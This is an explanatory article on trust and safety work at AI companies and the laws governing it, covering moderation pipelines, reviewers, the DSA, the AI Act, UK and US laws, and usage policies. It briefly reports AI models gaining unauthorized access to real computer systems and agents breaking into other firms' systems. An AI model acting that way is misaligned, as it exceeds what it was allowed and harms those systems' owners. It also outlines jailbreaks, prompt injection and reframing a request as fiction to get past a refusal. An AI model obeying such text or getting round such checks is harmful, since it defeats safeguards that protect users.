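# Trust and safety in commercial AI products and the legal duties it serves

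## What trust and safety work covers in an AI product

Trust and safety is the work a company does to prevent people from using its service to cause harm and to keep the service from harming its users. The term also covers the staff who do this work, the rules they write, and the tools they use to enforce them. At a company that sells a chatbot or an image generator, the work starts with deciding what customers may do with the model and can extend to reporting a customer to the police.

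The phrase "trust and safety" comes from online trading. In a 1999 press release, eBay announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program" offering escrow and customer support. In 2002 it appointed a former federal prosecutor to run a team that looked for fraud before money passed from buyer to seller, according to *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety* by Cryst, Grossman and colleagues. Other early teams dealt with spam, phishing and trolling. When social media arrived in the mid-2000s, teams that had mostly deleted content began to write rules on what users could post and build systems to enforce them, according to *Introduction to Trust & Safety* by TSPA, the field's professional association. The field now has an international standard, ISO's *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025), with recommendations for any organisation that manages "content- and conduct-related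 risks" in a public-facing digital service.

Shulruff and Menking (2026) point out in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* that people in the field still define trust and safety in two ways. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) uses the term for the teams that protect users from "harmful and unwanted experiences", while Cryst and colleagues use it for the study of how people abuse the internet to hurt others. The difference hardly mattered on eBay, but it matters for chatbots. A chatbot that encourages a lonely user's delusions does harm without any abuser being involved, and only TSPA's definition clearly covers that case.

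The main harm areas are these:

- Child abuse: people use image tools to make or alter sexual images of children, and text tools to write messages that groom them.
- Self-harm: a user tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or asks it for methods, and a bad answer can make things worse.
- Violence: users threaten or stalk someone, or plan an attack.
- Fraud: scammers order convincing scripts, fake identities and cloned voices.
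- Influence operations: a government or a hired firm runs large numbers of fake personas that push a political message.
- Hacking: attackers want malware and ways into other people's systems, and their questions often look like those of the people defending the systems.
- Weapons: a few users may seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or powerful explosives, where one success could kill a great many people.

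### How an AI service differs from a platform

A chatbot company's own model writes the answers, whereas a social network carries posts written by its users. Potapov, of the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation, writes in *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* that the company becomes "part of the production process" when someone uses its tool to make a coercive script or a cloned voice. The AI company has more responsibility than a platform but also more control, because it can train its model to decline, so that the harmful text is never written. A platform can act only on what a user has already written. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accordingly has one heading for safety through training and another for safety through "operation", meaning detection and enforcement.

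The control is limited, though, because a blackmailer's message may contain only persuasive prose and nothing explicit, and the blackmailer sends it on another service, where the AI company doesn't see it.

Chatbot conversations are also more private than public posts. Bystanders can report a harmful post, but a chatbot conversation usually involves only one person, who is unlikely to report it whether they want the harmful content or are the one being harmed. So the company depends much more on its own screening, and its software and sometimes its staff read conversations that users think of as confidential. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acknowledged this tension in August 2025, when it said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was not passing self-harm cases to the police, given the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations. Some features, such as shared links and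 the store where users publish their own versions of ChatGPT, do resemble a platform. This distinction matters legally. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the law on online intermediaries, for only some features of Claude.ai.

Finally, developers can't directly see much of how their models are used, because other businesses build products on them through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which their software sends requests to the model. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, found that developers had added safety features to their own products but required little of products built through the API. Anthropic, for example, uses hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, on its "first-party products", meaning the ones it runs itself. When someone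 uses another business's app, the developer may know which business is paying but not who the user is. Suspending that business's account to stop abuse would also cut off all of its innocent customers.

### One request, followed through

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his former business partner cheated him and that he knows where the partner lives. He says he wants to hurt the partner and asks for a plan.

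The company had, in a sense, already dealt with this request, because its policy staff had written a usage policy, the published rules on what customers and users may not do. OpenAI's *Usage Policies*, for instance, prohibit "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". Anthropic has outside specialists in fields such as terrorism and child safety test its models with difficult prompts, and it revises its rules and detection systems based on the results.

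Next, the model refuses because it has been trained to decline requests to plan violence, and it may urge him to talk to someone. On many services, the refusal is all he will ever notice. But he can try again and call it a scene for a novel, and a refusal does not stop him from acting on his stated plan to hurt someone.

Meanwhile, a separate model called a classifier scores the messages for a given kind of violation. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), and several can monitor the same conversation for different harms. If a score is high, the system can immediately steer the model's answer by adding instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the model from answering.

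The score can also trigger a human review. OpenAI said in 2025 that it sends conversations about harming others to a small team that is trained on its usage policies and can ban accounts. The reviewer has to judge whether the user is making a threat, describing a fantasy or actually writing a novel. If the user is a novelist, the flag was a false positive, meaning that the system marked harmless use as a violation.

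If the reviewer believes the threat, the company takes an enforcement action, in this case banning the account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may also close the user's other accounts and try to detect new ones. The man can appeal the ban. According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report*, a human agent reviews appeals of account terminations.

The last step is a referral, which OpenAI can make without waiting for the appeal. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may choose to pass the user's information to the police without a court order. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a clearing house that forwards reports to the police, so it would have had to file a report if the man had uploaded a known image of such abuse.

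This chain handles too many cases for any team to manage by reading. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026, so roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. The bans include people who broke the rules on which countries may use Claude, so the total is not a count of dangerous users. Over the same six months, Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports, 12,614 of which came from hash matching.

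### Who does the work

Anthropic has described how it organizes this work more fully than most companies. Its Safeguards team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. The team works on a model from the drafting of rules through training and testing to the investigation of live misuse. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the team's tests indicated that spammers could use it effectively. The team built new detection methods before the launch, and a way to turn the tool off for suspicious accounts. The company's account of its own work gives no headcount, but it describes one group that has a say at every stage, including while a product can still be changed.

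The team's leaders have come from product work as well as safety. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic’s New Safety Lead; The Startup Making Nvidia’s Software Easier To Use* that Anthropic had hired Dave Orr to run Safeguards. Orr had previously led Google's effort to put language models into its voice assistant.

OpenAI spreads the function over more departments. Its Critical Harm Operations group handles the most severe risks. *Cyber Operations Lead, Critical Harm Operations*, a job advertisement, describes daily work that includes covering review queues, meeting deadlines, and turning "policy ambiguity" and disagreements between reviewers into clear decision rules. Child safety investigators work in a different department, Intelligence & Investigations.

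Google came to AI with a large review operation already running. TSPA's *Policy Models* cites its video service, YouTube, as an example of the "industrial" approach, in which a central team writes detailed rules and a large workforce in many places applies them. A new company nearly always starts with a handful of generalists who cover everything from pornography to impersonation and might settle the hard cases in a weekly meeting. This costs little and is flexible while there are few users. Potapov writes that most growth-stage AI companies probably could see their product misused in ways they never intended, and possibly would not know. Potapov's job is to recruit such companies as members, so the claim deserves some skepticism, but it is plausible because a new voice or memory feature takes effect at once, while hiring takes months.

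Shulruff and Menking stress that most people in trust and safety are not content moderators. They interviewed 47 current and former professionals, mostly managers and directors, and found that their main motives included protecting users, but that they carried responsibility with limited autonomy. An earlier study by Denyer Willis, based on 64 interviews, concluded that such staff mainly protect their companies. Interviews may be a poor way to settle whether staff mainly protect users or companies, since people tend to describe their own motives favorably.

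### Outsourced reviewers

Companies contract out part of the review work. OpenAI's cyber operations lead, for example, manages reviewers supplied by "BPO partners" (business process outsourcing firms). Little is public about the working conditions of people in AI companies' enforcement queues. Most of the evidence concerns two related groups of workers who are easily mistaken for safety reviewers.

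One group grades answers for quality. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wanted and rate possible replies. They see no usernames, though they sometimes see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user. They are told to escalate anything with "potential safety concerns", but finding misuse is not their job. Microsoft has a similar workforce for its Copilot assistant. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026) found that these contractors faced a stream of requests for sexual images, and *Microsoft Copilot prompt reviewers report being flooded with explicit images* (Endicott, 2026) describes their accounts of such material arriving without warning. They see much of what a moderator sees, but their task is to pick the picture that better fits the prompt and does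 not include reporting the user, according to the A.V. Club's *Microsoft contracts humans to review Copilot's creepiest images*.

The other group labels examples for training. Before ChatGPT's release, workers at the outsourcing company Sama in Kenya spent months classifying hate speech and descriptions of sexual abuse so that the model would learn to avoid them. TIME put their pay at under $2 an hour, and one of them, Richard Mathenge, spoke of "serious trauma". OpenAI told TheWrap it believed it was paying $12.50 an hour for each worker, but Mathenge said about $1 reached them. Both figures could be true if the contractor kept the rest. By comparison, OpenAI's listing for a *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist*, an in-house investigator who also reviews a great deal of disturbing material, gives a salary of $158,400 to $220,000 a year plus equity.

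More recent evidence supports this. In May 2025 the human rights organisation Equidem published research on 116 data workers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, some of them at firms serving OpenAI and Meta. *Migrant data workers employed by third-party cos. for multinational tech firms*, a summary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, lists constant exposure to traumatic content without the required health protections, and retaliation against workers who organised. Meta replied that it requires its contractors to provide trained support on site 24 hours a day. Non-disclosure agreements also keep many of these workers from talking, which is probably one reason so little is known about the enforcement queues.

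### Alignment research and information security

Trust and safety is closely related to alignment research and information security. Alignment researchers try to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, including when no user is misusing it. Information security staff keep intruders out of the company's systems and data. Trust and safety staff mostly deal with people who log in with valid accounts and ask for things the rules forbid.

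Trust and safety work overlaps with alignment research in training models to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's Safeguards staff discuss with the training teams how Claude should behave, and when they find harmful outputs, the training teams can adjust the reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The work overlaps with security in dealing with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its training. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes bug bounty programs that pay outsiders to find holes in its classifiers as well as ordinary security flaws. Another overlap with security is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the model obeys them while working for an innocent user.

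Some incidents fall mainly outside trust and safety work. When Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, it described the changes that followed as "alignment and security" work. If a user had broken into the same systems with Claude's help, the case would have gone to Safeguards.

Companies also sometimes change how they divide this work between departments. In 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of VP of Research and Safety, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. The people who train OpenAI's models to refuse some requests now report to the same executive as the people who build the models, while the company's job advertisements list the staff who review and ban accounts under other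 departments.

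## Which laws apply to which AI services

A company needs to know which laws bind it before it can tell which parts of its trust and safety work are optional. Which laws apply depends on the product, the size of the company and sometimes the user. The company's home country rarely matters, because the laws below generally apply to any company that offers its service to people in the territory.

Whether a law applies usually depends first on the kind of service. The UK's Online Safety Act applies if users can share content with one another or search the web, and California's SB 243 applies if a chatbot can keep up a relationship with its user. Adding a feature can therefore bring a product under a law, even if nobody at the company thought of it as a legal decision.

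User numbers matter most in the EU, where the DSA reserves its strictest duties for services with at least 45 million average monthly users, about a tenth of the population. Each company counts its own users and publishes the figure at least every six months.

Laws covering the most capable models classify them by compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", while the California and New York laws use a threshold of 10^26. Compute is a crude measure of danger because newer models can do more with less, but a developer knows the figure before release. The state laws also have a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, which exempts universities and young companies from the heaviest duties.

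Some duties also depend on whether the user is a minor. Under SB 243, the extra duties apply once the operator knows that the user is a minor, which arguably gives companies a reason not to ask users their age.

These are the main rules as of December 2026. Where a fine has two figures, the maximum is normally the higher one.

| Law | Who it covers | Threshold | Regulator | Maximum fine | Date of effect |
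|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, general duties | Online intermediaries, including search engines and platforms | None for the basic duties | National regulators | 6% of global turnover | February 2024 |
| DSA, strictest tier | Very large platforms and search engines | 45 million monthly EU users, plus designation | European Commission | 6% of global turnover | Four months after notification; January 2027 for ChatGPT |
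| AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers | Extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, transparency | Providers and deployers of chatbots and generators | None | AI Office or national authorities | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, banned practices | Providers and deployers | None | AI Office or national authorities | €35 million or 7% | February 2025; sexual imagery ban 2 December 2026 |
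| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | A use on the Act's list, or a safety role in a regulated product | AI Office or national authorities | €15 million or 3% | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| UK Online Safety Act | User-to-user services, search services, pornography | None for the basic duties | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of global revenue | March 2025 (illegal content); July 2025 (children) |
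| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue above $500 million | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | None; extra duties for known minors | None; injured users sue | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | State attorney general and financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
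| Australia's online safety codes | Companion chatbots, among other services | None | eSafety Commissioner | A$49.5 million | March 2026 for chatbots |
| China's generative AI measures | Services open to the public in China | None; extra steps for services that can sway opinion | Cyberspace Administration | Set by other Chinese laws | August 2023 |

### How ChatGPT became a search engine

The DSA sets fairly light duties for all online intermediaries, which are companies that carry or store what other people provide. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates individual services for much heavier duties, either as very large online platforms (VLOPs), such as social networks and marketplaces, or as very large online search engines (VLOSEs).

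ChatGPT could fall into the heavier tier because of its web search feature. OpenAI launched the feature in October 2024 and published its number of EU users, as the DSA requires of search engines. The number rose from 11.2 million a month in the first filing to 41.3 million a month for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. By September 2025 it was 120.4 million, and the Commission began to consider a designation. The Commission was still considering this in late April 2026, when OpenAI reported about 159 million users, according to Brandstätter (2026) in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*.

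On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE). The designation was based on 159.1 million monthly search users, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, so the added duties start in January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must then assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to society, pay for yearly independent audits and give researchers access to data. The audience has since grown to 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

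The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, meaning that it responds to prompts of every kind and can search the web while doing so. The Commission considered the search function enough to make ChatGPT a search engine in law. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* describes this as a functional test, in which the company's own label for the product does not matter. By the same logic, any other assistant with web search could be designated a very large online search engine once it reports 45 million EU users.

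Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as an "intermediary service" that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The last phrase is the Commission's best argument that a system that writes its own answers can be a search engine, because it does not require a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) made this point six months before the designation. ChatGPT also reads the pages that a Google user would otherwise have opened.

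The "intermediary" requirement is harder to meet, because an intermediary handles other people's information and ChatGPT composes its own sentences. Verfassungsblog argues that ChatGPT counts as a hosting service because it stores feedback from its users. This argument seems weak, because storing what users type makes OpenAI the host of their words but doesn't make the model's reply somebody else's content. As of February 2026, no court had interpreted the definition for generative AI. OpenAI could ask a court to do so, since Amazon and Zalando have both challenged their own designations.

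The Commission could have designated ChatGPT as a platform instead of a search engine. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) treats it as a mixture of the two, partly because users can publish custom versions of it for others. A platform designation would have required a count of the people who use those versions, and no precise figure is public. Another reason to avoid the platform label, according to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, is that it might have given OpenAI a safe harbour, the rule that a company isn't liable for what its users upload. That argument probably overstates the difference between the labels. A search engine is also an intermediary, and the DSA's safe harbours protect only information that a user provides, so neither label obviously protects OpenAI from liability for text the model wrote.

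It is less clear whether the designation covers ordinary conversation, and the Commission had not published the full decision when commentators discussed this in early September. According to The Next Web, which drew on reporting by Politico, a request for the names of local election candidates should fall under the DSA, but a chat about whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, one of the European Parliament's main negotiators of the DSA, said the law's strongest duties do not cover risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency.

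Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) are more hopeful in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and they think the chat function could qualify as a related system. But they concede that a narrow reading has precedent, since the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

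Their argument is stronger for some harms than for others. ChatGPT gives answers with and without searching the web in the same window, so when OpenAI assesses risks involving elections or medical advice, it can hardly consider one kind of answer and ignore the other. But the connection to search is weak when a user confides in ChatGPT for months and it never looks anything up. The Commission will probably have to show how far it thinks the designation extends when it first questions OpenAI under these rules.

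A chatbot that is part of a social network falls under the DSA through that network. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as xAI's Grok is part of X. X was already a VLOP, so no one had to decide whether Grok was a search engine. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X after sexualised images made with Grok appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

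### The AI Act's two layers

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. For instance, GPT-6 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system OpenAI built around its models. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model normally has duties for the system but not the model.

Commission guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Every provider of such a model must document it and have a copyright policy. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the provider must normally also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises compliance, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to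 comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, impose fines and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, though it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after gaining its powers. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the Office's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other firms' systems, has led lawyers to debate how far the Act reaches.

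Providers can show that they meet the model duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

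Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code brought "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta must still comply with the Act, which binds every provider. A company that doesn't sign the Code has to prove its compliance another way, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright.

The Act also has rules for AI systems. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. Providers of systems that generate content must mark the output in a form that software can detect, and had until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems already on sale before August. The strictest duties for systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applicants, scoring exams or deciding on loans. Although a general chatbot is not classed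 as high-risk, a product that uses the same model to rank CVs is.

The EU has delayed those high-risk duties because many of the technical standards companies would have to follow did not exist yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties were due to start. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

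The amendments made the Act stricter in one respect. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the ban includes general-purpose image tools if such results are foreseeable and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards.

The amendments also gave the AI Office sole charge of supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside services designated under the DSA. ChatGPT falls into both categories. National authorities still supervise most chatbots built on another developer's model.

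### The UK's gap for one-to-one chatbots

RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) lists three ways a chatbot can come under the Online Safety Act, which the regulator Ofcom enforces: it lets users encounter each other's content, it searches the internet, or it publishes pornography. The search category is wider than the EU's. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a service qualifies if it searches more than one website or database, even if it doesn't offer to search the whole web.

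The UK's Online Safety Act leaves out chatbots that "only allow people to interact with the chatbot itself and no other users", according to Ofcom, as quoted by DW. A companion app such as Replika, where each user talks to an artificial friend, may therefore have no duties under the Act, according to the law firm CMS. This is an odd result for a law meant above all to protect children, because teenagers' private friendships with chatbots are among the uses that worry ministers most.

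Grok exposed the gap in February 2026, when Ofcom was investigating X over the sexualised images but decided not to investigate xAI, which offers Grok as a separate app, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. An image made in the app came under the Act only when someone shared it on a network such as X, where AI-made content that users share counts as user content.

The government then announced that it would close the gap, and the Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. It lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by secondary legislation, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains, so one-to-one chatbots have no new duties under that Act until ministers make regulations. The power concerns illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or assist serious listed offences, according to the wording quoted by Wiggin, another law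 firm. Emotional dependency isn't illegal, so that power alone would not cover it. A second law passed the same day, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, gives the government further powers over children's online safety. Lauro Fava of Pinsent Masons doubts the approach, saying chatbots would need tailored rules in a law that is already too prescriptive.

### American states and the federal government

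The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, so the states have written their own. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish some information about new models, and those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and will apply from 1 January 2027. The state has already opened registration for the companies it covers.

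Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. All three laws apply to the same few companies, but not to a start-up that pays to use one of their models.

SB 243, another California law, applies to companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots and video game characters whose replies are limited to the game. The law applies regardless of a company's compute or revenue, so even a company with ten employees can be liable. Users injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

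The federal government has tried to override state AI laws like these. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for draft legislation to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, though, and SB 53 remains in force. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were worried about AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. This probably makes it harder to pass a bill that only overrides state laws, but Congress could still agree to override them in exchange for stronger federal rules.

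### Australia and China

Australia regulates chatbots through industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner registers and enforces under the Online Safety Act 2021. Since March 2026 the codes have applied to companion chatbots, which must keep sexual material and content encouraging self-harm away from children, by checking users' ages where the risk is high. The codes already cover chatbots that talk to one user at a time, which the UK left out.

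China's main rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, have been in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in China, but not to tools that a company or laboratory uses only internally. A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Draft rules from December 2025 for human-like chatbots, such as companions, would also require a security assessment when a service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, far below the EU's threshold of 45 million.

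### One company run through the tests

Suppose a Canadian company called Brambleway has 300 employees and a turnover of €70 million. Its app gives each user one artificial friend, which remembers past conversations and can send pictures of itself. Brambleway built the friend by lightly fine-tuning another developer's open model. The app has 6 million monthly users in the EU and some in Britain, California and Australia. A fair number of its users are teenagers. The friend cannot search the web, and the app doesn't connect users with each other.

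Brambleway has far fewer than 45 million users, the DSA's threshold for its strictest duties. It stores what people type, so it is probably a hosting service with basic duties, such as giving users a way to report illegal content.

Under the AI Act, Brambleway is the provider of a system but not of a model. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the compute used to train the original. Brambleway must tell users that the friend is an AI and mark its pictures as artificial. The new ban also applies to Brambleway, so it needs safeguards that prevent people from easily misusing the picture feature against a classmate. A national authority supervises the company. Brambleway counts as a "small mid-cap", a new category for firms with fewer than 750 staff and at most €150 million in turnover, so its fines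 have a lower ceiling. Its maximum fine for breaching the transparency rules would be 3% of turnover, or €2.1 million, instead of €15 million.

Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover Brambleway for now, provided that its AI friend doesn't produce pornography. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois don't apply either, because Brambleway's revenue is far too small and it hasn't trained a model on the scale they cover. But California's SB 243 and Australia's codes each apply in full as soon as Brambleway has one user there.

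Then a product manager proposes letting users publish the friends they design for other people to chat with. If Brambleway agrees, it becomes an online platform under the DSA and a user-to-user service under the British Act on the day the feature goes live.

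## Writing usage policies and passing them on to business customers

Much of what AI companies forbid is legal. In most countries, an adult may ask for an erotic story and a party volunteer may draft a leaflet, but some usage policies ban one or the other. These policies bind users because they form part of the terms of service or of a model's licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 different restrictions. Anthropic had 69 of them, OpenAI had 46 and the start-up Writer had 14. Twenty-six developers explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, but only nine restricted political content and only eight restricted medical advice.

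### From a harm to a written rule

Companies often write new rules in response to misuse their staff have already seen. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already banned this, but the rules were scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) gathered them into one section on deceptive campaigns, in force since 12 November. One clause in the *Usage Policy* covers the fairly new tactic of setting up supposedly unrelated websites that all make the same claim, so that search engines and chatbots repeat it.

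Anthropic's staff draft rules using what the company calls the Unified Harm Framework, which covers five kinds of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and harm to individual autonomy. They also consider how likely the misuse is and how large its effects would be. A network of fake news sites, for example, can distort public debate, ruin a competitor and steer readers without their knowledge, even though it injures nobody physically. Anthropic describes the framework as a lens and not a grading system, so it is hard for outsiders to check why one harm led to a ban and another only to a condition. Some rules also fit the framework awkwardly, such as the 2026 policy's ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", where the possible victim is Claude.

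Outside experts test Claude with difficult prompts to look for gaps, a process Anthropic calls Policy Vulnerability Testing. Before the 2024 US election, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, helped Anthropic work out when Claude might give outdated information. Users had done nothing wrong, so a new rule for them would not have helped. Anthropic instead added a banner on Claude.ai that sent people with election questions to sources such as TurboVote.

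### From the rule to the model's behaviour

A published rule is usually too general for a reviewer or a classifier to apply directly. Anthropic bans fake personas created "in order to mislead people", but nobody can see a user's purpose in a chat log. A user who asks for 30 restaurant reviews in different voices may be planning to post fake reviews, or may be a programmer who needs sample text for a new website. An internal guideline therefore has to list signs of the purpose that staff can observe, such as whether the restaurant exists and whether the user also wants names and profile pictures for the reviewers. It also needs a default for cases that stay unclear. Companies publish little of this guidance, with good reason, because spammers could use a list of signs to avoid detection. As a result, a banned user can read the rule but not the test that staff applied.

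The next step is to train the model. Klyman distinguishes a usage policy, which governs users, from a model behaviour policy, which governs what the model does. Companies can start by filtering the training data, as OpenAI did when it removed some erotic material from the data for GPT-4. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Meta listed the risks it wanted this training to reduce in Llama 2, and they closely matched the prohibitions in the model's licence.

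A model should not refuse every conversation that touches on a prohibited subject. Anthropic bans the promotion of suicide, but someone who mentions suicidal thoughts has broken no rule and may need an answer. Anthropic worked with ThroughLine, a crisis support organisation, so that Claude would respond to such people with some nuance instead of refusing to engage. Claude can also be stricter than the policy, and Anthropic warns that a blocked answer "does not by itself indicate a violation".

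In 2026, Anthropic tested its election rules with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, including requests to write campaign material. Using both kinds of request shows whether a model refuses too much or too little.

### Three subjects, four policies

Companies set quite different rules on the same subject. The table compares the current rules of OpenAI and Anthropic with Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Midjourney's *Community Guidelines*, which cover an image generator.

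| Company | Political persuasion | Sexual content | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans "political campaigning", lobbying and election interference | Bans "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content" and sexual content about minors; no general ban on adult material | Bans tools that give others "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement |
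| Anthropic | Allows campaigning; bans deception, such as fabricated endorsements | Bans sexually explicit content, including "erotic chats" | Requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure that AI was used |
| Google | Bans "misleading claims" about democratic processes that are meant to deceive | Bans content made for "pornography or sexual gratification" | Bans deceptive claims of expertise, and harmful automated decisions without human supervision |
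| Midjourney | Bans images "for political campaigns" | Bans nudity and "sexualized imagery" | No rule |

Anthropic has changed its usage policy most on politics. It used to ban all lobbying and campaign content, but narrowed the ban to deception, disruption and the targeting of voters after users found that it hindered policy research, civic education and political writing, according to the company's *Usage policy update* (2025). The November 2026 policy goes further by dropping the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, as Rijo notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). Campaigns can apparently now use Claude to write a different letter to every voter if the letters are honest about who sent them, although Anthropic's privacy and surveillance rules still limit how campaigns may collect voters' data. OpenAI still bans campaigning, while SpaceXSI's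 *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers Grok, has no rule on it.

OpenAI's policy on sexual content is the most permissive of the four, though ChatGPT may still refuse a request that the policy allows. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work. Anthropic's section has no such exception, so on a plain reading a novelist who asks Claude for a sex scene breaks the rules.

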